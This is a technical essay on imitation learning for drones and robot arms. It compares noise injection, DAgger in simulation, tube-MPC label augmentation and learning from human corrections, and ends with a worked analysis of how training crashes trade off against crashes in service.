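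Researchers also dispute why chunking helps robot arms. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that it mainly compensates for learners seeing only the last frame or two, while human experts also use memory. When they replaced these experts with ones that responded only to the current state, short chunks usually worked best. On a furniture-assembly task, changing the expert mattered much more than measures to reduce growing errors. Learners with a long enough memory did best when they took a new observation after every action. If Zeng and colleagues are right, a fast drone would gain more from a memory of recent images than from longer chunks.

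### Where noise does harm

A fixed level of noise is as strong beside a tree as in open air. With the sideways noise of 0.55 metres a second from the DART example, and a pilot who removes a tenth of any deviation at each step, the drone's position varies around the intended path with a standard deviation of about 0.13 metres. If the path clears a trunk by 0.3 metres, the drone hits it on about one pass in 115, or roughly once every four minutes in woodland with a trunk every two seconds. Doubling the noise would raise the collision rate to about one pass in nine.

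The risk of disturbing the expert is easier to manage than the risk of running the learner. It doesn't depend on how badly the learner would fly, and engineers can start with weak noise and increase it gradually. They could also reduce the noise near obstacles, but the data would then contain fewer examples of the expert recovering close to an obstacle, which the learner needs most.

Human experts raise other problems. DART's analysis assumes that noise doesn't change how the expert behaves, and Laskey and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for people. A pilot who feels the drone twitch may overcorrect, as can happen under shared control. Pilots also react late. If the delay is half a second and commands are recorded ten times a second, each image is stored with a command that responds to the image five steps earlier. This mismatch hardly matters in steady flight, but it matters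 more with noise because the images change faster.

Tahara, Sasaki and colleagues (2022), in *Disturbance-injected Robust Imitation Learning with Task Achievement*, found that noise injection produced poor policies when some demonstrations were much better than others. They got better results on an excavation task, in simulation and on a real robot, by giving more weight to successful demonstrations.

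*Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021) criticises DART for assuming that each state has a single best action. Suppose the pilot commands −1 to pass a tree on the left in half the demonstrations, and +1 to pass it on the right in the other half. A learner that averages these commands outputs 0, so its error is 1 every time. DART would then add sideways noise as strong as the pilot's turns.

The assumptions behind the 2025 theorem also fit a drone following a fixed path in open air much better than one choosing its way through a forest. Near an obstacle, an MPC expert may switch from steering left to steering right when the drone moves a few centimetres, so its response isn't smooth. Zhang and colleagues say their assumptions don't strictly cover MPC, though they expect the result to extend to piecewise smooth experts. Two flights that pass a tree trunk on opposite sides also move apart for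 a while, so runs under the expert don't always converge.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that, in theory, near-optimal imitation doesn't require repeated interaction with the expert, but they leave open how much it would help in practice. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* gives one reason to expect a benefit when the expert is unreliable. In its tests on step-by-step arithmetic, a little noise in the demonstrations sometimes helped behaviour cloning, but long, noisy demonstrations ruined it. Learners trained on the same noisy expert's responses to their own partial solutions remained stable. These tests didn't involve a physical machine. On a physical machine, querying the expert about the learner's own states usually means letting the learner reach them.

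## Can the unfinished stage be kept off the real machine?

Engineers can also run the unfinished policy in a simulator, where it can reach the states its own actions lead to and a crash only requires a restart. They then put only the finished policy on the real machine. If they have a good model of how the machine moves, they can calculate what the expert would do in states that neither the expert nor the learner has visited.

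### Training in simulation with a privileged expert

The usual procedure is DAgger inside a simulator:

1. Engineers simulate the machine, its surroundings and its sensors.
2. They write an expert that reads the simulator's internal state, including the exact position of every obstacle. Researchers call such an expert privileged, because the learner will never have this information.
3. They run the rounds of DAgger, with the learner acting on the simulated sensor readings alone.
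4. They copy the finished policy to the real machine.

Running the partly trained policy alone is harmless in a simulator, so engineers can choose β solely to improve learning. The simulator can pause while the expert plans, so labels don't arrive late. The data can also include the last moments before a collision, which the woodland drone's data lacked.

Kaufmann, Loquercio and colleagues used a procedure of this kind in *Deep Drone Acrobatics* (2020) to teach a quadrotor power loops, barrel rolls and flips. An unfinished policy would probably crash a real drone on most attempts at these manoeuvres. The expert controller knew the drone's exact state, while the learner had to imitate the expert using a camera and motion sensors. The finished policy then flew the manoeuvres on a real drone without further training, at accelerations of up to 3g.

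*Learning Agile, Vision-based Drone Flight* (2023), a later account of this work, credits the successful transfer to abstraction, meaning that the learner received simplified sensor data instead of the raw readings. For example, the movement of a few tracked points looks much the same in a simulator as in a real forest, even if the simulated bark and light look nothing like those in the forest.

Another approach, domain randomisation, is to vary the simulation so much that reality looks like one more variation. In *Deep Drone Racing* (2019), Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues found that a policy trained on plenty of simulated data coped better with changes in lighting and visual distractions than one trained only on real data. A simulator can therefore improve a policy as well as protect the drone, at least where the main difficulty is visual variety. In *Learning High-Speed Flight in the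 Wild* (2021), Loquercio and colleagues trained a policy to fly from depth images by imitating a privileged planner.

### Three rounds in a simulated forest

*Aero-VPA*, from November 2026, uses the same kind of expert, but its results are much less encouraging. Its learner chooses a velocity and a turning rate from a colour and depth image, the drone's motion and the direction of the next waypoint. The expert plans a path on an exact map of the trees.

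A policy trained by behaviour cloning on about 5.5 million frames from the expert's flights completed none of 60 missions when it flew alone, although its median error was 0.02 metres a second on recorded flights it had not trained on. The policy had learned to repeat its last command, which was one of its inputs. The expert changes its commands so gradually that repeating the last one is nearly always right on the expert's flights, but it doesn't steer the drone around a tree. When the researcher replaced the last command with one from another frame, the output typically changed by 0.85 metres a second, compared with 0.01 when the researcher replaced the camera image.

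Three rounds of DAgger followed, each with 201 missions. These rounds used a gate that switched control between the learner and the expert, although the general description of the method calls for a mixture of their commands. The expert took over if, for example, the drone came too close to an obstacle, flew too low or strayed more than 1.5 metres from the path. It gave control back after two seconds on track, and it labelled every state the drone visited.

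| Round | Policy flying | Its share of the flight | Crashes in 201 missions | Success of the retrained policy on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cloned policy | About 50% | 28 | 21.1% |
| 2 | Policy from round 1 | 63% | 5 | 12.8% |
| 3 | Policy from round 2 | 64% | 10 | 11.1% to 15.6% (four versions) |

The last column comes from 180 test missions flown in new forests without the expert. DAgger clearly beat cloning, but the later rounds brought no further gain. Each version was trained only once, so the drop after the second round could be chance variation in training. In the densest forests, where trunks were 3.5 metres apart, even the best policy completed only 4 of 60 missions. A safety filter raised that policy's overall success rate to 52.2%, but 22.2% of missions still ended in a crash.

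There were 43 crashes during data collection in the simulator, even though the gate and the expert had the position of every tree, which no pilot or onboard monitor would have. On a real drone, those crashes would have meant 43 recoveries and probably many repairs.

The retrained policies were given the right labels but didn't learn to reproduce them. On the states that the round-1 policy reached, its commands typically differed from the expert's by 0.49 metres a second, and the cloned policy's by 0.50. DAgger's guarantee is weak when such errors remain. Some labels may also have been impossible to infer. In 34% of the frames from the round-1 policy's flights, the expert's chosen direction was outside the camera's view or had an invalid depth reading, compared with 3.7% on the expert's own flights. Messikommer and colleagues found the same difficulty with experts that use information the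 learner can't observe.

### Planning inside a tube

A computed label needs neither a real flight nor a simulated one through the state in question. Tagliabue and How (2023), in *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust Policies from MPC*, obtain such labels from tube MPC, a form of MPC for machines that face disturbances of a known maximum size. It plans a path x̄ and commands ū as if there were no disturbance. A simple feedback rule then corrects any deviation from the plan:

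u = ū + K(x − x̄),

where x is the actual state, u is the executed command and K is a fixed matrix. For a linear model x′ = Ax + Bu + w with a bounded disturbance w, the deviation e = x − x̄ follows

e′ = (A + BK)e + w.

If the feedback shrinks deviations and the disturbance stays within its bound, the machine never leaves a certain region around the plan. The tube is the space this region sweeps out along the path. The planner keeps the path far enough from every obstacle for the whole tube to fit.

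The tube therefore shows in advance which states a disturbance could lead to, and the feedback rule gives the right command in each of them. Tagliabue and How record one flight by the expert, pick extra states x⁺ in the tube at every step and label each with

u⁺ = ū + K(x⁺ − x̄).

They call this sampling augmentation. The learner trains on the recorded pairs and the computed ones together.

Take the one-variable machine from earlier, with a disturbance w of at most 0.1 metres a step: x′ = 1.2x + u + w. With the expert's feedback K = −0.7, the deviation follows e′ = 0.5e + w. A deviation of 0.2 metres can grow to at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the tube extends 0.2 metres to either side of the plan. Suppose the plan is to stay at x̄ = 1, which takes a constant command of ū = −0.2. The two edges of the tube then give these labels:

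| Sampled state x⁺ | Computed label u⁺ | Next state without a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.2 − 0.7 × (−0.2) = −0.06 | 0.9 |
| 1.2 | −0.2 − 0.7 × 0.2 = −0.34 | 1.1 |

Both labels halve the deviation. The undisturbed flight contains only x = 1 with the command −0.2, so a policy cloned from it could respond to deviations in any way. The two computed pairs are enough to teach a linear learner the correct response.

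Adding noise to the real machine would reach these states only slowly. If w varied at random between −0.1 and 0.1, the deviation would have a standard deviation of about 0.07 metres, and it would approach 0.2 metres only after a long run of large disturbances in the same direction. Sampling reaches the edge of the tube directly, without disturbing the real drone.

### One demonstration for a figure of eight

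The expert for the real drone tracked eight numbers describing its position, velocity and tilt. Tagliabue and How enclosed the tube in a box and tried two ways of sampling it. Sampling every corner gives 2⁸ = 256 extra states per step, while sampling the centre of every face gives 16. A seven-second flight at ten steps a second therefore yields 70 recorded pairs, plus 17,920 computed pairs from the corners or 1,120 from the faces. The smaller set worked about as well and took far less time to train on.

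They compared methods on a simulated figure-of-eight flight. A flight counted as a success if the drone stayed within its state limits throughout. The test flights included wind with a force of 25% to 30% of the drone's weight, which only the methods with random disturbances had included in training.

| Method | Success in wind | Demonstrations before success first averaged 100% | Limits broken during collection? |
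|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0% | Never | No |
| DAgger | 97.6% | Never | Yes |
| Behaviour cloning with random disturbances | 98.7% | 15 | No |
| DAgger with random disturbances | 99.1% | 20 | Yes |
| Behaviour cloning with samples from 5% of the tube | 53.5% | Never | No |
| Behaviour cloning with samples from the faces of the tube | 99.9% | 1 | No |

The better methods have similar final success rates, so the main gain is that fewer flights are needed. The fifth row shows that the tube itself matters, because adding states close to the recorded path wasn't enough. DAgger also reached full success after one demonstration when Tagliabue and How added tube samples, but the expert alone flies DAgger's first round, so the learner never had to act before its training was finished.

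The comparison favours the tube in one respect. The engineers had sized it for forces of up to 35% of the drone's weight, so the test winds were within the bound they had given the expert. The methods with random disturbances used similar information, but plain cloning and plain DAgger used none.

On a real drone, a policy trained from one simulated demonstration flew the figure of eight at up to 3.4 metres a second while three leaf blowers pushed it off course. In another test, the expert flew a single circular demonstration on the real drone, and the policy trained from it coped with a hanging load and a board that added drag, neither of which was in the demonstration. A direct comparison used policies trained in simulation to fly circles in wind with a hanging load. The policy trained from one demonstration stayed within 3.6 centimetres of the expert's path on average, measured horizontally,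 while one trained with DAgger and random disturbances needed 20 demonstrations to stay within 4.3 centimetres.

### A flip from two demonstrations

A linear model works near hover but not for a full flip. For this manoeuvre, the feedback that holds the drone in the tube is itself an MPC problem, and solving it again for every sampled state would take too long. Tagliabue and How solve it once at each step of the recorded flight and calculate how a small change in the state would change the command. This gives a different matrix K for each step. Calculating K takes about a third as long as a full solution, and the same matrix works for every sample at that step.

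The labels are then only approximate, and their error can grow with the square of the distance from the recorded state. To correct for this, the researchers discard the computed data after the first round of training and continue with a new demonstration that is labelled exactly.

In simulation, one demonstration was enough for the drone to stay within its limits on every test flight, with and without wind. DAgger with random disturbances needed about 60 demonstrations without wind and more than 100 with it. Tagliabue and How report that the earlier acrobatics experiment used 150 demonstrations.

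The policy flown on the real drone was trained using two simulated demonstrations, with data collection and training taking about 100 seconds. It completed five flips in a row, each rotation taking about half a second, then three with a hanging load and three with a drag board. For the last six, the researchers strengthened the drone's low-level attitude controller, which had not been designed for the extra load. Eleven flips without a failure are impressive for so little training, but they are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 24%.

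The method depends on an expert with a model, so it can't learn from a human pilot. It also computes states, not images. The real drone flew a fixed route and got its position from motion-capture cameras or onboard estimation software. Training the woodland drone would require the image its camera would capture from 20 centimetres closer to a trunk. A computer can calculate the right turn for that position, but the image has to come from a renderer or a real flight.

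### Choosing which states to compute

An expert that is an algorithm can label any state, so engineers must decide which states are worth labelling. The tube selects those that a disturbance could cause. In *Deep Learning Quadcopter Control via Risk-Aware Active Learning*, Andersson, Wzorek and Doherty (2017) choose them by risk instead. Their learner copied a trajectory optimiser that avoids moving obstacles, and a resampling technique took into account where failures would be serious. An evenly drawn sample would have taught the learner mainly about empty space, because in most situations no obstacle is close. The resulting network met the safety requirements, ran at least 50 times faster than the optimiser, and was small enough for the microcontroller of a nano-quadcopter.

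In *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, Wang and Kantor (2026) use the learner's own errors to choose the states. They first collect interventions as in HG-DAgger. A computer then shifts the states in the recorded interventions and labels each shifted state with a smooth path back to what the expert did. The shifts are random, with covariance

Σ = (‖W‖² / tr Σ̂) · Σ̂.

As in DART, Σ̂ describes the learner's errors on recorded data. Its trace, tr Σ̂, is the sum of the variances on its diagonal, and W is the error the learner settles into when it acts. In the DART example, Σ̂ was [0.10, 0.01; 0.01, 0.01], so its trace was 0.11. If ‖W‖ is 0.5, the formula multiplies Σ̂ by 0.25/0.11, or about 2.3, whereas engineers using DART have to guess this factor.

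Wang and Kantor estimate W in a simulator by having the learner follow recorded interventions with part of the expert's action mixed in. Averaging the two actions could again steer between two good routes and into the obstacle, so they use the learner to blend them. The learner is a diffusion policy, which produces an action by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The computer adds some noise to the expert's action, and the learner removes it. With more noise, the result depends more on the learner. They measure the error at 13 levels of blending and extrapolate to estimate the error when the learner acts alone.

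On a simulated arm moving in a plane, the success rate after five rounds was 87.3% with HG-DAgger and 89.3% with the added recovery data. The best of five fixed noise levels did equally well, so the advantage over a well-chosen fixed level is not having to search for one. The best fixed level fell as the learner improved, from 8–16 units in the first round to 2–4 by the fourth, which suggests that noise tuned only at the start would later be too strong.

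In a photorealistic simulation of an arm reaching into an engine, success rose from 57.4% to 68.8% after one round. After the second round, the advantage shrank to about five points, roughly the size of the uncertainty. The shifted states in this test kept the original camera images, so the images no longer quite matched the arm's position.

All these experiments used a simulated arm and a planning algorithm as the expert. On a real robot, a computer would still generate the recovery data, but the unfinished policy would have to control the robot to produce the interventions. The method gets more training data from each risky moment and could reduce the number of rounds.

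### The first real flight

Tagliabue and How split the learner's expected error on the real machine into two parts:

real error = simulated error + (real error − simulated error).

This is true by definition, but it shows the limits of more training in the same simulator. More rounds and labels reduce the simulated error. The term in brackets depends on how the simulator differs from the real machine, and it can grow while the simulated error falls.

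Suppose a learner has copied the one-variable expert perfectly in a simulator, so each step halves any deviation. On the real machine, every command takes effect two steps late, which at ten commands a second is a delay of 0.2 seconds. The deviation now follows

x_(t+1) = 1.2x_t − 0.7x_(t−2).

It swings from side to side, and the swings grow by about 6% a step, or roughly twentyfold in five seconds. No number of successful simulated flights would have revealed this. The example is plausible, because the simulated drone in *Aero-VPA* responded with about the same delay.

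The tube doesn't protect against this delay either. A late correction acts like a disturbance, which inside the tube could be as large as 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 metres, but the tube allows for only 0.1 metres. Engineers who knew about the delay could include it in the model or plan for a wider tube. An error they hadn't thought of would be covered only if the disturbance bound happened to be large enough.

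Some differences between simulation and the real machine are easy to foresee but hard to simulate well. For outdoor flight, *Aero-VPA* predicts that sunlight will interfere with the depth camera, thin branches will go undetected, and errors in measured distance will grow roughly with the square of the distance. Gusts and the air pushed back by the ground would also make the drone follow its commands less accurately. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found with their Crazyflie that, even indoors, the model can be much less accurate for the real drone than for the simulated one.

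The plan for *Aero-VPA*'s real flights therefore includes much the same protection as an unfinished policy would need. The drone is to fly first on a tether and then freely inside a net, with foam obstacles and a pilot who can take over by radio. Its speed limit rises from 1 to 3 and then 5 metres a second, but only after it meets the criteria for the previous level. It is then to fly in sparse forest and finally in dense forest. None of this has begun, because the system hasn't yet passed the required tests in simulation.

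A simulator can replace hundreds of dangerous flights with a few cautious ones, but engineers can't be certain from simulation alone that training is over. If the drone drifts towards a tree on its first real flight, they will correct the simulator or collect real data and train again, so the policy on that flight will have been only partly trained. *Aero-VPA* already includes a plan to retrain part of its policy on a small amount of real flight data.

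## Does keeping the learner out of control give a worse policy in the end?

Letting a partly trained policy control a real vehicle is worth the risk only if it makes the final policy better. It did for Pan and colleagues' fast car, but in Kahn and colleagues' simulated forest and K. C. and Lee's hovering tests, learners that never took control during training did at least as well as those trained with DAgger. The results may differ because Pan and colleagues compared training on the learner's data with plain behaviour cloning, while the other two teams used methods that deliberately make the expert's data more varied.

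### Weak and strong learners

The answer may also depend on how complicated a policy the learner can represent. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, using 100 random grids of 15 by 15 squares. A simulated robot had 30 steps to reach a goal worth 10 points and stay there, while avoiding the 8% of squares that carried a 10-point penalty. Each move had a 0.16 probability of taking the robot to a neighbouring square other than the one it had chosen. The expert was an algorithm that calculated the best move from every square. One learner trained only on the expert's runs, while the other started with a single expert run and then used DAgger.

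With linear classifiers, the DAgger learner scored higher than the other learner, but neither matched the expert. With decision trees up to 100 levels deep, both learners reached the expert's score at the same rate. Making labels random with probability 0.3 slowed both by about the same amount.

A linear learner can't get every square right, so it matters which squares appear most often in its training data, and DAgger collects more data from the squares the learner reaches. The mix matters less for a deep tree, which can get one square right without getting another wrong. The random slips probably helped the cloned trees too. They pushed the expert off its route about once in six moves, so its runs already contained recoveries, much as they do with noise injection, whereas a pilot flying in calm air would supply fewer.

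### Ten people teaching a robot arm

The same team then replaced the algorithm with people. A robot arm had to push one object out of a cluster of four until its centre was at least 10 centimetres from the others. Ten students each gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. Each student then gave 40 more demonstrations and, separately, labelled 40 of the learner's runs in two rounds of 20. To label a run, they watched a video of it at half speed and used a mouse to show how the robot should have moved.

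Policies trained on demonstrations alone succeeded about 60% of the time, while policies trained partly on the learner's runs succeeded about 40% of the time. Both methods had 60 runs per person, and the team tested each policy on 30 starting arrangements.

Poor labels are one likely cause. Five of the students later tried to reproduce, with the mouse, the commands they had given while driving the arm. The correlation between the original and reproduced commands was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extending the arm, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The learner's runs also seem to have been harder to learn from. They often put the arm where it had to back up or change direction sharply, which rarely happened when a person was driving. On held-out runs, the learner's average error in extending the arm was 3.4 millimetres with these data and 2.1 with demonstrations alone. The higher error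 could come from either cause or both, because inconsistent labels also raise the held-out error.

The study is good evidence against labelling from video, but weaker evidence against methods such as HG-DAgger, in which the machine carries out the person's corrections.

### When the learner's own data mislead it

Rollouts can make the learned policy worse even if every label is correct. In another simulation by Laskey and colleagues, the task was to slide an object to a target. In a region well beyond the target, the object was four times as heavy, and the expert used a different linear rule to control it. The learner could represent only one linear rule. The expert stayed out of the heavy region, so a learner trained on the expert's runs needed only one rule and matched the expert's performance. The DAgger learner entered the heavy region, collected labels there and learned a compromise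 between the two rules. Averaged over 200 trials, its performance never reached the expert's.

The team also proved that DAgger can settle on the wrong policy even with unlimited data. In their example, a machine chooses left or right three times, and the learner has only two policies to pick from, "always left" and "always right". The expert first chooses left, which leads to the left branch with probability 3/4 and the right branch with probability 1/4. Choosing right first always leads to the right branch. The expert then chooses left twice on the left branch or right twice on the right branch.

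"Always left" disagrees with the expert 0.5 times per run on average, and "always right" disagrees once, so "always left" is the better policy. The learner adopts whichever command is more common in its data. The expert's runs contain 2.5 lefts and 0.5 rights on average, so with enough runs the learner chooses "always left".

Suppose DAgger starts with one demonstration that ends on the right branch. The data contain one left and two rights, so the learner chooses "always right". Every later rollout produces the labels left, right, right, so the learner never changes its policy. The chance of this is 1 in 4 with one starting demonstration, 1 in 256 with four and about 1 in 2,400 with ten.

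This is consistent with DAgger's guarantee, which compares the learner with the best available policy on the states in its data. On those states, "always right" is the better of the two. The example is artificial, since even a very simple learner could act differently on each branch. But it shows how a bad first policy can fill the data with states that a good policy would rarely visit. Starting with more expert data reduces this problem, and on a real drone it would also make the first rollouts safer.

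### Do long tasks favour rollouts?

The classical case for rollouts on long tasks relies on the εT² bound. Foster and colleagues remove one factor of T from this bound when the expert is deterministic and one policy, used at every step, can represent it exactly. Their proof counts flights that contain a mistake instead of individual wrong commands.

If the expert and the learner fly from the same starting point in the same gusts, their flights are identical until they first disagree. The probability ρ of at least one disagreement is therefore the same whichever of them is flying, and distribution shift doesn't affect it. If the total reward for a flight lies between 0 and R, the learner scores at most ρR less than the expert on average.

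With the earlier figures of one wrong command in 1,000 and 300 commands per flight, ρ could be as high as 0.3. With R = 300, the loss could then be 90, the same as the classical bound. The improvement comes from how quickly ρ falls as the learner sees more demonstrations. After n demonstrated flights, with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected loss ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. T doesn't appear in the formula, except through R if longer flights can earn more reward.

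If a flight earns 1 for avoiding a crash and 0 otherwise, then R = 1 and the bound doesn't depend on the flight's length. But if the logarithm is 20, it takes 16,000 demonstrations to limit the learner to one more crash per 100 flights than the expert. The logarithm would be much larger for a neural network with many parameters. So the theorem can't certify a real drone, but it removes a general reason to expect rollouts to help on long tasks.

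In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, lengthening the task from 50 to 500 steps did little harm to the cloned policy. A simulated car that had to avoid obstacles did slightly worse over longer distances. The learners had the same network design as their experts, so they could represent the experts' policies exactly, which a network that copies a human pilot may not be able to do.

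If the learner can't represent the expert, the extra factor of T can return. Foster and colleagues also construct a two-step task in which rollouts help for a different reason. The expert's first action follows a very complicated random pattern, but its second action corrects the first in a simple way. Cloning has to learn the complicated pattern, whereas DAgger can ignore it and learn only the correction. A rough equivalent in flight would be a pilot who chooses unpredictably which side of a tree to pass but always returns to the route in the same way.

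The argument about identical flights also holds only when agreement is exact, so it doesn't cover continuous commands. For those, Zhang and colleagues rely on noise in the demonstrations.

### Robots that learn from corrections

Many robotics teams now run their policies and record human corrections. The policy is often a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It learns first from demonstrations and then from human takeovers like those in HG-DAgger.

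What the person does after taking over makes a difference. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked operators to move the robot back to a familiar position before completing the current step. The attempt ended after that step, because later steps would have started from states that the learner might not reach by itself. Their policy, a smaller network trained separately for each task, controlled two arms that hung up shirts, sealed food containers and packed takeaway boxes.

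On shirt hanging, the policy succeeded in 78.3% of 60 trials after training on five hours of data. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75% on a similar task with 5,345 demonstrations, which Hu and colleagues estimate took about 89 hours. The robots were different, and with 60 trials the true success rate could be from about 66% to 87%. The two systems therefore performed about equally well, but the newer one needed far less data. On their own robot, Hu and colleagues found RaC at least twice as data-efficient as plain demonstrations and consistently better than HG-DAgger. The training data also included attempts that the robot finished without help, which did not count towards the budget.

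Moving back lets the robot try again. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, the robot has an 87.5% chance of succeeding within three attempts. People don't seem to demonstrate moving back much unless asked. In a simulated assembly task without the rule, operators recorded three to ten times as much data pushing the task forward as moving back.

Taking over is harder when the robot has hands. If the operator's fingers are in a different position from the robot's, the robot's fingers jump at the handover. Zhu, Yao and colleagues dealt with this on a robot with two 20-joint hands in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026). Their system stores the robot's positions from the last five seconds, and the operator chooses a moment before the mistake for the robot to return to. The operator uses a screen to line up their hands with the robot's.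 Over the next two seconds, the hand command changes smoothly from the robot's last command to the operator's.

Each task began with 200 demonstrations, followed by up to two rounds of 50 corrections. The success rate over 20 trials for passing a marker from one hand to the other rose from 10% to 65% after the first round and 70% after the second. On all four tasks that allowed takeovers, policies trained with corrections beat policies trained on the same number of episodes using only demonstrations. This comparison favours corrections, however, because 100 corrections took about 3.9 hours and 100 demonstrations about 2.0. The team could have recorded about 395 demonstrations in the time needed for 200 demonstrations and 100 corrections.

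A fifth task was to turn the marker within one hand. Moving the fingers back to an earlier position doesn't put the marker back where it was, so the operator couldn't take over. The team instead let the policy act and improved it by reinforcement learning, while a person recorded only whether each attempt succeeded. Success rose from 50% to 100% in 100 attempts. The same method raised success at passing the marker between hands from 70% to 100% in 150 attempts. Twenty successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

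Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, also combine corrections with practice. Their robot makes espresso, folds laundry and assembles boxes, sometimes with a person ready to take over. Using data from all the attempts, a second network learns to predict how many steps remain until the task succeeds. An action counts as good if it lowers the predicted number of steps by enough, and corrections always count as good. The model trains on both good and bad actions, each tagged as such, and in use the tag is set to "good".

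On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. In one run, the robot made espresso for 13 hours. Physical Intelligence's own summary, *π*0.6* (2025), reports success rates above 90%. The main baseline was the same model trained on demonstrations without the extra data from the robot, so some of the gain may come simply from having more data. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, a 2026 paper on retail robots, adapts the method to humanoids, with an operator who intervenes only when the robot behaves erratically or starts to fail.

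Amin and colleagues doubt that corrections alone are enough. Taking over disrupts the robot, the quality of corrections varies, and corrections do little to make the robot faster. When the robot acts on its own, it gathers evidence about which of its own actions work. An expert who always stays in control can't provide this evidence, however varied the demonstrations are.

### From slow arms to aircraft

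The arm studies show that ordinary demonstrations leave a lot of room for improvement, but not that the learner has to take control to achieve it. This is because none of them compared corrections with noise injection or with a planner that flies somewhat like the learner, which are the main alternatives to running the learner in flight.

Robot arms also recover from mistakes more easily than drones. Zhang and colleagues compare the stability that an arm's low-level controller provides with the ease of recovery in DAgger's theory. A drone's built-in stabiliser protects it less because it doesn't correct the drone's path.

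The takeover methods would need a lot of space in the air. At 6 metres a second, a two-second blend would cover 12 metres, and returning to where the drone was five seconds earlier would mean flying back 30 metres. Even at the woodland drone's 1.5 metres a second, the blend would take 3 metres, about the distance between neighbouring trunks. The drone also couldn't see where it was going as it flew backwards, because its main camera faces forwards. A slow drone with cameras on all sides could perhaps back away from a tree and try another gap, as Hu and colleagues' robot does with a shirt, but an aeroplane couldn't, because it has to keep moving forwards to stay up.

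On the other hand, a fast machine may gain more from its own rollouts, because its mistakes carry it into unfamiliar states sooner. Pan and colleagues' car improved a great deal from brief periods of learner control. Collecting this data may therefore be riskiest on the machines that need it most.

The failure rates also differ greatly. A robot that drops one shirt in five is useful for research, but a drone that crashes that often has little use. An increase in success from 10% to 65% is weak evidence that rollouts would reduce crashes from three in 1,000 flights to one.

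### Adding up the crashes

Suppose an engineer can choose between two methods. One causes 20 crashes in training, and its finished policy then crashes once in 1,000 flights. The other causes none in training, but its policy crashes three times in 1,000. After N flights in service, the expected totals are

20 + 0.001N and 0.003N.

After 1,000 flights, the method that runs the learner has caused 21 crashes, and the method that keeps the learner out of control has caused 3. After 10,000 flights, both have caused 30. After 100,000, the method that runs the learner has caused 120 and the other has caused 300.

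Flights by every drone that uses the policy count toward the break-even point. A hundred delivery drones making ten flights a day each would reach it in ten days, while one research drone making ten flights a week would need about 19 years. If every major update to the policy meant another 20 training crashes, each update would need another 10,000 flights to offset those crashes.

Crashes in training and in service rarely cost the same. If c is the cost of a training crash divided by the cost of a crash in service, the methods break even at

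N = 20c / (0.003 − 0.001) = 10,000c.

| Cost of a training crash compared with one in service | Break-even point |
|---|---|
| Five times as much | 50,000 flights |
| The same | 10,000 flights |
| One tenth | 1,000 flights |
| One hundredth | 100 flights |

A training crash may be worse than a crash in service if it destroys the only prototype and delays a project by months. It may be far less serious if the drone trains inside a net but will fly over people in service. In a simulator, a crash does almost no harm (c is close to zero), so almost any improvement in the finished policy is worth the crashes.

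The calculation also assumes that running the learner will produce the better policy, but the evidence doesn't guarantee this. If there is only a 50% chance that it will, and both policies crash three times in 1,000 flights when it doesn't, the expected saving halves and the break-even point at equal costs rises to 20,000 flights. If the finished policies are equally good, later flights never make up for the training crashes. With the kind of video labels that Laskey and colleagues tested, an engineer might get both more crashes in training and a worse policy.

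It is also hard to find out which case applies. Engineers would need about 7,800 test flights with each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one and three crashes in 1,000 flights at the usual 5% significance level. They should expect about 31 crashes in those tests, more than the 20 in training. With 60 flights, the number of trials Hu and colleagues ran for each task, even the worse policy would have an 83% chance of finishing without a crash.

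Adding up costs also treats a crash that injures a bystander as equivalent to some number of broken drones. An engineer may instead start with a limit on crashes in service. If the limit is two per 1,000 flights, the policy that crashes three times per 1,000 is unacceptable, even if it makes few flights and its training avoided 20 crashes.
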